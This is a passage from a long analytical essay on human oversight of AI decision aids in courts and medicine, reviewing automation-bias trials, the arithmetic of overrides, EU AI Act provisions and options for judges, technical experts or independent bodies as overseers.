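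In the published counts, the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Following it every time would have left 92 errors, while the doctors' final answers contained 128. The doctors corrected 34% of the AI's wrong answers but ended up with a wrong answer in 10% of the cases where it was right. By the earlier formula, review at those rates reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time. The test may be unfair to doctors, though, because a written question leaves out whatever they would have learned from examining the patient.

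The sources shown beside the AI's answers had a mixed effect. When doctors had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only eight of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers with apparent support may simply have been more plausible. Still, the difference suggests a limit on what the Los Angeles result can show. A law student can check whether a quoted payment date appears in the file, but a textbook passage can be genuine and relevant and still leave a doctor with the wrong diagnosis.

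The following table compares four studies that tested people and AI both separately and together.

| Study and task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues: bail decisions | No significant difference from judge with score | No significant difference from judge alone | More errors than the judge on missed hearings and violent crime |
| Worledge and colleagues: legal requirements in debt cases | 88% correct | 94% correct | 93% correct |
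| Chanda and colleagues: dermatology questions | 71% correct | 83% correct | 87.5% correct |
| Goh and colleagues: diagnosis of written cases | Median score 74% | Median score 76% | 16 points above doctors alone |

In the debt cases, students with the assistant scored one point higher than the assistant alone, a difference too small to count as a reliable gain. The last row comes from a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which some of 50 doctors had access to GPT-4. The scores are from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors barely improved with access to a model that did much better than they did, so having good advice available was not enough.

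Later trials found larger benefits from AI, but no clear benefit from adding the doctor. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial showed that a doctor with AI necessarily does better than the AI alone.

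Doctors who know about AI's weaknesses can still accept its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those fell by about 28 points. Because every doctor had AI advice, the trial doesn't show how bad advice compares with no advice. The rate of planted errors was also much higher than a hospital would knowingly accept.

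A trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist gives some reason to doubt that doctors simply copy AI in practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers did little better than chance at telling from doctors' notes whether the doctor had received the chatbot's assessment, so the doctors evidently didn't paste its conclusions into their notes. The notes don't show whether the doctors checked the assessments carefully or paid them little attention.

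The largest experiment with judges has a similar gap. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to different combinations of training and access to JudgeGPT, an assistant the researchers built on GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani law. They estimated that a district with a typical share of judges who had both access and specific training resolved 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. In blind comparisons, a language model rated the trained judges' later opinions better than their earlier ones 59% of the time, compared with 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other.

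These results are encouraging for a court with a backlog, but they provide little evidence about how well review works, because none of them measures the number of mistakes in JudgeGPT's answers or the share that judges caught. A litigant who doesn't notice an invented precedent won't appeal because of it, and the researchers could not yet measure how often appeals succeeded, since those cases can take years. A fluent opinion may also rest on a wrong reading of the law.

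Some errors get through human review. PYMNTS, a trade news site, reports that two judges acknowledged their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that later proved to contain errors. Nobody knows how many similar errors judges have caught in review, or how many remain undiscovered.

The models in these studies, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, are also weaker than the ones vendors now sell, and the same reviewers may improve a better model's outputs less.

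### Do people rely too much on AI?

Green concluded in 2022 that the great majority of research shows people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Green argues that people struggle to judge which outputs are wrong, so they reject accurate advice, accept inaccurate advice, and override algorithms in the wrong cases. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but in several places they did so to detain people who would have been released under the tool's recommendations. Green adds that the usual remedies have not worked as well as hoped, since automation bias can persist after training and explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs.

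Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed much of the same research on judges and were less worried about deference. They found that risk scores had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, that judges often overrode them, and that the evidence did not suggest over-reliance. In their view, the tool's declining influence in Virginia should reduce concern about automation bias.

Both accounts accept that judges often override risk scores. Green considers many of those overrides failures of oversight because they made decisions worse, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see them as evidence that judges think for themselves. Both can be right, because a judge who rejects good advice is overseeing the tool poorly without relying on it too much.

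Green's conclusion is too sweeping. In Dane County the judge made fewer errors than the score, and in Los Angeles students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Even in the study by Angelova and colleagues, a few judges improved on the algorithm. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their screening tool's errors. People can oversee some systems in some conditions, but a court can't assume that its own judges can oversee its own system.

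Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's finding that judges often ignore risk scores gives courts little reason to expect that judges will catch errors in AI summaries. Their review is not exhaustive, draws mostly on American studies of simple statistical scores, and leaves out legal research and document drafting. A bail judge has usually formed some view of a defendant's risk and can compare the score with it, but a judge who reads an AI summary instead of the file has much less to check it against. The medical trials with planted errors suggest that people in a comparable position do follow wrong advice.

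### Why frequent overrides are not enough

A judge's override rate alone doesn't show whether review reduces errors. Suppose a score gives the wrong recommendation in 200 of 1,000 bail cases, and two judges each override it 300 times. One judge corrects 180 errors but overturns 120 correct recommendations, which reduces the number of errors to 140. The other overrides at random, correcting 60 errors and overturning 240 correct recommendations, which nearly doubles the number of errors to 380.

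A high override rate can be a warning that either the score or the judges' overrides are poor. Review helps only when most overrides are right. If judges override 30% of recommendations, more than half of those overrides must be right, so review can improve on the score only if the score is wrong more than 15% of the time.

To show that review works, a study needs a standard of correctness that does not come from the reviewer or the system. Worledge and colleagues had three trained annotators examine each file and used the majority answer. Such a standard is harder to set where people dispute the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, where a vendor's statistical measure may differ from what discrimination law requires. Without agreement on which outcome was right, it is hard to show that the AI led the reviewer away from it. For a criminal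 sentence or an award of damages, researchers may be able to check only parts of the decision, such as whether the cited evidence exists.

A study should also report d and f separately, as the counts from Chanda and colleagues allow, because an average can improve while people become worse at resisting bad advice. Reporting both figures for different groups of defendants would show whether review protects each group equally. To tell whether the output influenced reviewers or they merely agreed with it, researchers need to know what reviewers would have decided without it. Researchers in the Dane County trial learned this by withholding the score at random. Researchers also need the AI's results without human review, or they may credit the reviewer with the system's accuracy.

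A good study should give reviewers their usual caseload and time, and errors should be about as rare as they are in practice. Such a study is expensive because it needs many cases. If a system errs in 2% of cases, researchers would need about 5,000 cases to get 100 errors, and more to compare groups of defendants. Planting errors costs less, but reviewers who meet them often may become more alert than they would be at work. The Los Angeles experiment met more of these conditions than any other study of legal work described here, but it did not use court staff, apply their four-minute limit or include enough serious defects to show whether reviewers would catch them.

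## What a reviewer must know and be able to do

A judge who is free to reject a risk score may still be unable to tell when they should. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer must be able to change the system or its effects (causal power), know enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy (epistemic access), control their own attention and actions (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

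Under this definition, a judge with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, but is an effective overseer only if they also want to do the job properly. The definition does not specify how much of each condition is enough for a bail decision. It is mainly useful as a checklist for finding which conditions a law or a court has left out.

### What the AI Act requires

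Article 14(4) of the AI Act binds the vendor. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the vendor must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables reviewers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A bail judge would have to be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies, such as a sudden run of high scores
- remain aware of automation bias
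- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 7 means a 7% risk or a place on a ten-point scale
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26(2) requires the court to use reviewers who have competence, training and authority, as well as "the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article doesn't mention time, so a judge who wanted shorter lists would have to argue that time counts as support.

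Sterz and colleagues find most, but not all, of their conditions in these two articles. The Act has little that corresponds to the condition of fitting intentions, because it regulates conduct rather than motives. Article 14(4) also covers understanding the system's output but doesn't mention its input, and a judge who can't see which convictions went into a score can't notice that one belongs to somebody else.

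The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve little. A vendor could try to meet it with a warning on the login screen. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on vendors does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a vendor doesn't decide how many files a judge must finish in a morning. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, make a similar criticism of the Act's overall approach to oversight. The vendor must identify the oversight measures but knows less than the court about how judges will use the system, and the Act doesn't require the two to work out the measures together before first use.

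### Knowledge of the subject and of the system

A bail judge uses knowledge of the subject to recognize when a recommendation makes no sense for a particular defendant. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was strongest in studies whose participants had no stake in the task or no knowledge of it. The four studies that found no such bias all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Expertise helps, but very experienced radiologists still did badly in the mammogram experiment with planted errors.

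A judge's expertise also covers only part of what a risk score does. Like the Dutch probation officers, a judge can't tell from individual files whether the scores are accurate, so the judge needs to know how the system performed in tests.

Reviewers often lack this knowledge. A 2025 paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) draws on past cases and published research to challenge common assumptions about the people who oversee automated decisions, including that they know what to do. In the Basque Country, judges use a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police there reportedly often had too little training to interpret its results. Some bank employees interviewed for HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) didn't know whether their lending system used fixed rules or AI, or what its limits were.

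Sterz and colleagues require a reviewer to have only enough technical knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight. A judge should know what the score predicts and over what period, which records it uses and how old they are, whose cases the vendor tested it on, and for which kinds of defendant it fails most often. The judge doesn't need to read code, which would be of little use during a hearing.

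Knowing where the system fails can turn a harmful reviewer into a useful one. In the earlier example, the system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and the judge corrects half of the wrong outputs but spoils 5% of the right ones. If the judge reviews every case, errors rise from 20 to 59. Now suppose the court learns that ten of the 20 errors fall among 50 defendants who recently moved from another state, because the system has no access to their old records. If the judge reviews only those 50 cases, they correct five errors and add two, so the total falls to 17. The review now helps because a fifth of those 50 outputs are wrong, compared with 2% overall, even though the judge is no better at reviewing than before.

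A vendor's optimistic accuracy figure can weaken review. Lijo's test suggested this for AI reviewers, and people respond similarly. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave people different accuracy rates for the same AI. People followed it more often when the researchers implied that it was highly accurate, although its real accuracy never changed.

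### Evidence and time

For a risk score, access to the evidence means the screen lists the facts behind the number. If it shows "two missed hearings", the judge can ask the defendant why. For a summary, it means each statement links to the passage it came from, as in the Los Angeles assistant for debt cases. This information has to be on the screen when the judge decides. A court that keeps it in a manual or sends it on request has met the requirement only formally.

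A judge with forty files to review in a three-and-a-half-hour morning has a little over five minutes for each, including the hearing. The EDPS notes that the time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Checking that a photograph shows a person driving is quick, while deciding whether it shows an offence takes longer. Similarly, a judge can confirm in seconds that a name matches, but needs more time to reconsider whether someone should be detained.

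### Authority, power to stop and motive

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change a category. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. At the banks that HIIG studied, front-desk staff could see the credit score but had no say when the system gave a clear yes or no. Counting these staff as humans in the loop would overstate the protection for most applicants.

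Judges are harder to instruct than job advisers, but overriding the system can still count against them. The EDPS notes that reviewers may hold back from overriding for fear that the system will turn out to have been right. A court might also publish how many cases each judge closes, and careful review will lower that number. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats reviewers' authority as real only if overriding the system does not hurt their careers by lowering their measured throughput.

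Stopping the system is a different power from rejecting one output. A judge who notices that the scores have gone wrong can ignore them in their own courtroom while colleagues go on using them. Article 26(5) requires the court as an organisation to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. In practice, a judge needs someone to call who can switch the system off that day, and the court needs a way to hear cases without it. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

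Even a reviewer with knowledge and authority may have no reason to use them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), software compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

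A bail judge has a milder version of the same conflict. The judge has to clear the list but also slow down and question the tool that helps clear it. Sterz and colleagues describe this as a role conflict, and it is one reason to have someone else monitor the system as a whole. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about the design of oversight work, suggests that a satisfying job makes reviewers more likely to have suitable intentions, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. A badly designed job can also raise f, since Sterz and colleagues cite the possibility that bored reviewers override outputs to feel needed.

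### Remedies that researchers have tried

Courts turn to training more readily than to any other remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training later showed less automation bias, so it recommends including real examples of wrong outputs. The evidence for general courses is weaker. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that wrong advice lowered the scores of the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial, about 70% of whom chose to consult the AI. But the trial had no untrained group, so the doctors might have done worse without the course.

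There is better evidence for warning reviewers at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 doctors who had been trained in AI. Each doctor judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. It may also overstate the benefit, because other models may be better at spotting planted errors than errors they would have made themselves.

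Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which explanations improved decisions, studies in which they made no difference, and others in which they increased reliance on wrong advice. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. A court should be wary of a vendor that offers explanations as a safeguard without testing whether they help people reject wrong outputs.

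Several experiments have tested whether people do better when they form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios with AI advice, half of it wrong. When the advice was wrong, the odds of a right answer were about 1.9 times as high for those who had recorded their own answer first. When the advice was right, that group's odds were about 18% lower, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If the drop is real, it matters a great deal in a court whose system is right 98% of the time.

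The benefit disappeared with a more accurate AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, doctors who made their own diagnosis first scored 82% on average, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. Those who started alone took about a minute longer per case. That difference may be chance, but it would add 38 minutes over forty bail files.

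In the same trial, the AI often repeated the doctor's diagnoses when it could see them. In a sample of 29 cases where it answered after the doctor, it repeated all three of the doctor's suggested diagnoses 48% of the time. When it answered first, its answer included all three in only 3% of cases. A judge who enters a view before asking the system for a second opinion may likewise get the same view back.

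Kokje and colleagues tried a version that saves time. People decided whether two photographs showed the same man, and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The AI was wrong in 7.5% of cases. The published percentages give the following results in the terms used earlier:

| | AI's answer shown from the start | AI's answer shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected (d) | 72% | 62% |
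| Right outputs spoiled (f) | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Errors after review | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in total errors was not significant. When people had decided first, they changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but they also corrected fewer wrong ones. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had independently made the same mistake, so no disagreement appeared and nobody looked again. A court that uses such alerts should also recheck some of the cases where the person and the AI agree.

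A second reviewer can reduce or increase errors, depending on whether an override needs one of them or both. Suppose the system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each independently correct half of the wrong outputs and wrongly change 5% of the right ones. If either can override the system alone, about 101 errors remain. If both must agree, about 17 remain, fewer than with one reviewer or none. Real reviewers read the same file and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The EDPS considers two people deciding without seeing each other's answers less prone to bias than a second person checking the first one's decision, but it gives no figures for the effect of either arrangement.

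The AI Act requires more than one reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either person can block a false match. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

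Planted errors keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare. Airport X-ray systems use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictional weapon into the image of a bag at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends the idea but doesn't report how much it improves detection. A court could put altered scores into copies of closed files and count how many its judges notice to get a rough estimate of d. It would have to keep the altered files out of real defendants' cases.

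Many courts would also ask for written reasons whenever a judge departs from the system. The aim is sensible, but the rule makes it easier to agree with the system than to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. This evidence is indirect, because labelling is very different from judging. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make reviewers more attentive, but warn that some will let a wrong output stand if they would have to file a report and can't explain their doubts. A court could reduce this risk by asking for a short reason in every case, including when the judge agrees with the system.

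### What can wait until after the purchase

A court can fix some weaknesses in its review process by changing its own rules and staffing, but others depend on what the vendor built or agreed to provide.

| Requirement | What the court can supply later | What the vendor must build or promise |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Experienced judges | Nothing |
| Knowledge of the system's limits | Training with examples of failure | Test results for different kinds of case, or access for the court to run its own tests |
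| Evidence behind an output | The full case file | A display of the inputs, links to sources, and logs |
| Time | Shorter lists | Nothing |
| Authority and motive | Protection for judges who override, and targets that don't reward speed alone | An override that takes no more steps than acceptance |
| Power to stop | A person with authority to suspend use, and a way to work without the system | A stop function that leaves the rest of the case software running |
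| An independent first view | An instruction to decide before looking | A setting that hides the output until the judge has recorded a view |

If the software has no setting to hide its scores, a clerk can keep them out of the file until the judge has made a note. Test access is harder to replace. The court can compare past scores with what happened to released defendants, but unless it can run chosen cases through the system, it can't find out, for instance, whether changing only a defendant's address changes the score.

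Logs are harder still, because nobody can create them afterwards. Corrêa and colleagues explain that Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record their operation, which makes monitoring possible. Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep those logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the system runs on the vendor's servers, the court may control none of them. Suppose a defendant appeals after eight months and asks what the judge saw when making the decision. If the vendor has since deleted the log and updated the model, running the case again may produce a different score, and neither the judge nor the appeal court can recover the original.

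## Judges, technical experts or an independent body as overseers

A court that buys a risk-scoring system has to name the people who will oversee it, and EU law leaves that choice largely open. The court could pick the judges who see the scores, technical staff who follow the system across all cases, or people from an independent body.

### The judge who hears the case

Of the possible overseers, a bail judge can learn the most about the defendant. The judge can ask why someone missed a hearing, listen to both lawyers and request a document the software never had. The judge can also reject the software's recommendation and release the defendant, which technical staff and regulators have no power to do. The judge must give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the order, but no minister or senior colleague may dictate the result.

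That authority ends with the case. The judge can't order the vendor to fix the software, and usually learns nothing about how the score affected people in other courtrooms.

For some software, a judge's check is enough. *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings* (Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna, 2024) describes how judges in many Italian courts dictate the minutes of a hearing to speech recognition software. The lawyers and parties see the text on a second screen and can point out mistakes as they appear. Nobody in the room can explain how the software turns speech into text, but everyone heard what the judge dictated and can compare it with the screen. The check won't be perfect, because a lawyer preparing the next question won't be reading closely. Still, it involves people with opposing interests and happens before the minutes have any legal effect.

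Contini and colleagues conclude that judges can use AI they don't understand without endangering judicial values, as long as they can compare the output with the input. A bail judge can't check a risk score this way, because the file contains no correct score to compare it with. For such systems, Contini and colleagues find that the AI Act's remedies fall short because of their cost or organisational and technical complexity.

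In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) considers what follows if courts make the judges who use decision support systems responsible for overseeing those systems under the Act. Banks examines judges' professional duties, skills, motives and biases, and finds the task "too big for judges-in-the-loop alone".

Oversight has a broad task under Article 14(2) of the Act, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025). It should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. A judge who rejects a wrong score protects one defendant. If the software makes the same mistake about everyone who has recently moved house, the other defendants still depend on their own judges to catch it.

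Judges who review scores separately can also undermine the consistency that is one reason for buying the system. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, the outline of a Dutch research project, raises the possibility that judges will use their discretion in different ways, so that defendants receive individual justice unequally and the court loses that consistency. Suppose 100 people with near-identical files all receive a recommendation for release. If one judge overrides it in one case out of 20 and another in one case out of three, some of these people will stay in jail because of which judge they had. Judges differed in this way long before courts had software, so the override doesn't create the problem, but it does make any consistency a vendor promises depend on the judges.

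The software may also change how judges explain their decisions. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites UNESCO's warning that judges' reasons may become a defence of their choice not to follow the system. A defendant would then read why the judge disagreed with the software, when the law requires the court to explain why it sent them to jail. Satterthwaite also reports the UN Secretary-General's concern that judges could face reprisals for departing from recommendations.

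Banks wants judges to take part in oversight. The article proposes an alternative way of involving them, intended to meet the Act's requirements while protecting judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

Judges can do useful oversight work outside individual cases. A court might give three judges a day each month to read closed cases in which colleagues departed from the score. They could decide which departures were legally sound and tell the technical staff what to look for. This would use their legal knowledge without asking them to run a hearing at the same time. They would still need someone else to explain how the software behaves.

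### Experts who can see every case

Technical experts can examine all the scores a system has produced and, if the contract gives them access, test the software on invented files. If the court authorizes them, they can correct a faulty data feed or restore an earlier version. They never meet defendants and have no say in decisions about their liberty.

Someone needs this wider view because the way people use a tool changes after its launch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Megan Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

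An analyst who tracks changes in the software's scores will often need a lawyer's help to interpret them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that monitoring needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one. If the number of high scores doubles in a week, the software may have broken or the police may have arrested a violent gang, and a prosecutor could find out which with one phone call.

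Other questions remain open no matter how much data an expert has. Suppose an expert tests a risk score on two groups of 1,000 released defendants each. In the first group, 200 people miss a hearing, and in the second, 400 do. The score works equally well in both groups by two common measures: half of the people it flags as high risk miss a hearing, and it flags half of those who miss one.

| | First group | Second group |
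|---|---|---|
| People who miss a hearing | 200 | 400 |
| People flagged as high risk | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged people who miss a hearing | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged people who attend every hearing | 100 | 200 |
| Share of all reliable attenders who were flagged | 12.5% | 33.3% |

In both groups, a high score means a 50% chance of missing a hearing. But a person who would have attended every hearing is about 2.7 times as likely to get a high score in the second group as in the first.

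The vendor can't tune this conflict away. Let p be the share of a group who miss a hearing, v the share of flagged people who miss one, and c the share of those missing a hearing whom the score flags. Then the share of reliable attenders who get a high score is:

False alarm rate = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If v and c are the same for both groups and the score produces any false alarms, the group with the larger p will have a higher false alarm rate. To equalise the false alarm rates, the vendor would have to let v or c differ between the groups. An expert can show the court this trade-off and build whichever version the court chooses, but judges or legislators must decide whether the law on equal treatment permits that version.

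The expert's employer matters as much as the expert's skill. *Moving forward* (2023) is an opinion on court technology by the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe. It notes that in several member states the executive is responsible for introducing new technology in the courts. Many states also leave the design of systems to private companies, and a few companies tend to control the AI. The CCJE fears that if judges come to depend on such tools, the tools' designers will in effect be making the decisions.

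For example, an analyst at the justice ministry could lower a bail score's cut-off for "high risk" from a 30% chance of a missed hearing to 25%. The system would then recommend detention for more people without any new law, and no single case file would show that the policy had changed. An auditor paid by the vendor has a different problem, because they may lose the next contract if they write a harsh report.

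Monitoring also produces information about judges. To estimate how often judges correct the software's errors and how often they add new ones, an expert has to know which recommendations they rejected. A ministry could use the same records to identify judges who depart from the software's recommendations. The CCJE warns that officials could use performance data to impose efficiency targets and criticise judges who miss them. It also opposes any use of technology to predict an individual judge's decisions.

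The experts should therefore work for the judiciary, and their regular reports should not identify judges. Anonymity is hard to preserve in a court with three bail judges, where everyone will guess which judge each figure describes. Employing the experts is also expensive. The CCJE expects that courts may have to offer higher salaries to the IT specialists who run and update their systems.

### A body outside the court

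*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (*Media Laws*, 2026) argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges because they may lack full control over the systems they use. The paper proposes dedicated oversight bodies in which people help design a system and also review its use. It also discusses the criticism that human oversight can legitimise the indiscriminate use of AI in the public sector, including the courts.

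Green proposed a similar move from human to institutional oversight in 2022. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

An independent body could compare courts that have bought the same product, which neither a judge nor one court's technical staff can easily do. With the right legal powers, it could also compel a vendor to hand over test results that a customer could only request. But it would miss most errors in individual cases. Suppose a country's courts make 20,000 bail decisions a year using a score that is wrong in 2% of them. A body that rereads 200 randomly chosen files would see about four of the 400 wrong outputs. It would learn more by running test files through the software, but those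 tests wouldn't release anyone already detained.

For systems that assist judges, Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires each member state to appoint an outside supervisor, either its data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. The supervisor can obtain the vendor's documentation, the data used to train and test the system and, in narrower circumstances, the system's source code. But its work must not affect judicial independence or interfere with courts when they act in their judicial capacity.

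In practice the authority supervises the product but not the judge's decision. It can ask a vendor why a score underestimates the risk for drug users and require a correction. Only an appeal court can examine why a judge followed the score in a particular case. Much of court management falls between these two areas, and nobody clearly supervises it. For example, the CCJE regards scheduling hearings and allocating cases as functions that judges should control, even though the number of files on a judge's list looks like an administrative matter.

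A court can't avoid supervision of its AI systems simply by having a judge review their outputs. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes draft European Commission guidelines, open for consultation until 23 June 2026, on which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, a high-risk system remains high-risk if the person added to review it can't in fact overturn its output.

In 2023, before the Act became law, the CCJE warned that oversight of the security and protection of court data could threaten judicial independence if the executive or a data protection authority carried it out. It wanted states to create supervisory bodies within the judiciary instead. The exemption in Article 74(8) partly addresses this concern, since the authority may not interfere with a judge's decision. But if the authority orders a popular system off the market, it will still change how hundreds of judges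 work within days. Supervision by judges also has a drawback, because they would be investigating a system that other judges chose and want to keep.

### Who oversees the overseers

An independent body can be lazy, timid or too friendly with vendors, so it needs checks of its own. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Politicians have to face another election, courts can strike down their laws, and no office holds all the power. Legal scholarship on AI has drawn six principles for human oversight from this idea of institutionalised distrust:

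- Justification: an institution should have to defend its use of a system, with evidence that its overseers can do their job.
- Periodic mandates: auditors should rotate, so that they don't grow dependent on the companies they check.
- Collective decisions: several people should decide together, because one of them may be biased or corrupt.
- Limited powers: no oversight body should be able to expand its role without another competent body to check it.
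- Accountability: people should be able to appeal, and overseers who fail through negligence or intent should face consequences.
- Transparency: the public should be able to find out how the oversight works and how well it performs.

These principles deal better with bad motives than with a lack of skill, and some of them conflict. A two-year limit on an auditor's term makes it harder for a vendor to win over the auditor, but it may also force the auditor out just after they have learned how court software works. Groups can cancel out their members' errors, but they can also amplify them when everyone follows the first person to speak. Justification is the most useful of the six for a court because it requires evidence before anyone relies on the reviewer.

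Meta's Oversight Board is an example of an outside body, although it deals with social media posts, not court cases. Meta created it to hear appeals against its decisions to remove or keep content on Facebook and Instagram. Five-member panels decide the cases. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's recommendations on wider policy.

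In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board decided a case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly placed the cartoon in a bank of forbidden images, and its software automatically removed matching posts. The board found that 215 people had appealed against these removals and that 98% had won. Yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the board, so Meta's reviewers had been correcting the error one post at a time without removing its cause. The board ordered Meta to restore the post in the case and recommended that it recheck any banked image with a high rate of successful appeals.

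The same thing could easily happen in a bail court whose judges keep rejecting a faulty score. Someone has to count the rejections and have the authority to question the vendor about them. The board's record is less reassuring on independence, since Meta set the board up and funds it through a trust. Its members also see only a tiny share of Meta's decisions, and wrongly deleting a cartoon does far less harm than wrongly detaining a defendant.

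State bodies have also had successes. The Dutch justice inspectorate exposed the faults in the OXREC risk score, but only about eight years after the probation service introduced it. An oversight body with broad powers protects nobody until it investigates, so a court should set a date for the first outside test rather than wait for a complaint.

### Giving judge and software separate tasks

A proposed alternative to all these arrangements is for the court to break judicial work into smaller tasks and give each one to either the judge or the software, so that they never share a task. The software would take self-contained tasks that don't require a judge, such as receiving filings, organising documents, transcribing hearings and formatting finished judgments. Before handing over any task, the court would have to confirm that the particular tool can do it.

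The difficult cases arise when the judge's contribution can't be separated from the AI's, as when software answers a question about the case or drafts the decision. For these, the proposal calls for deliberately choosing between judge and AI, even if that means banning AI from parts of judicial work. Its supporters think Green's written justifications would help, but they expect some institutions to produce artificial ones to get a system approved.

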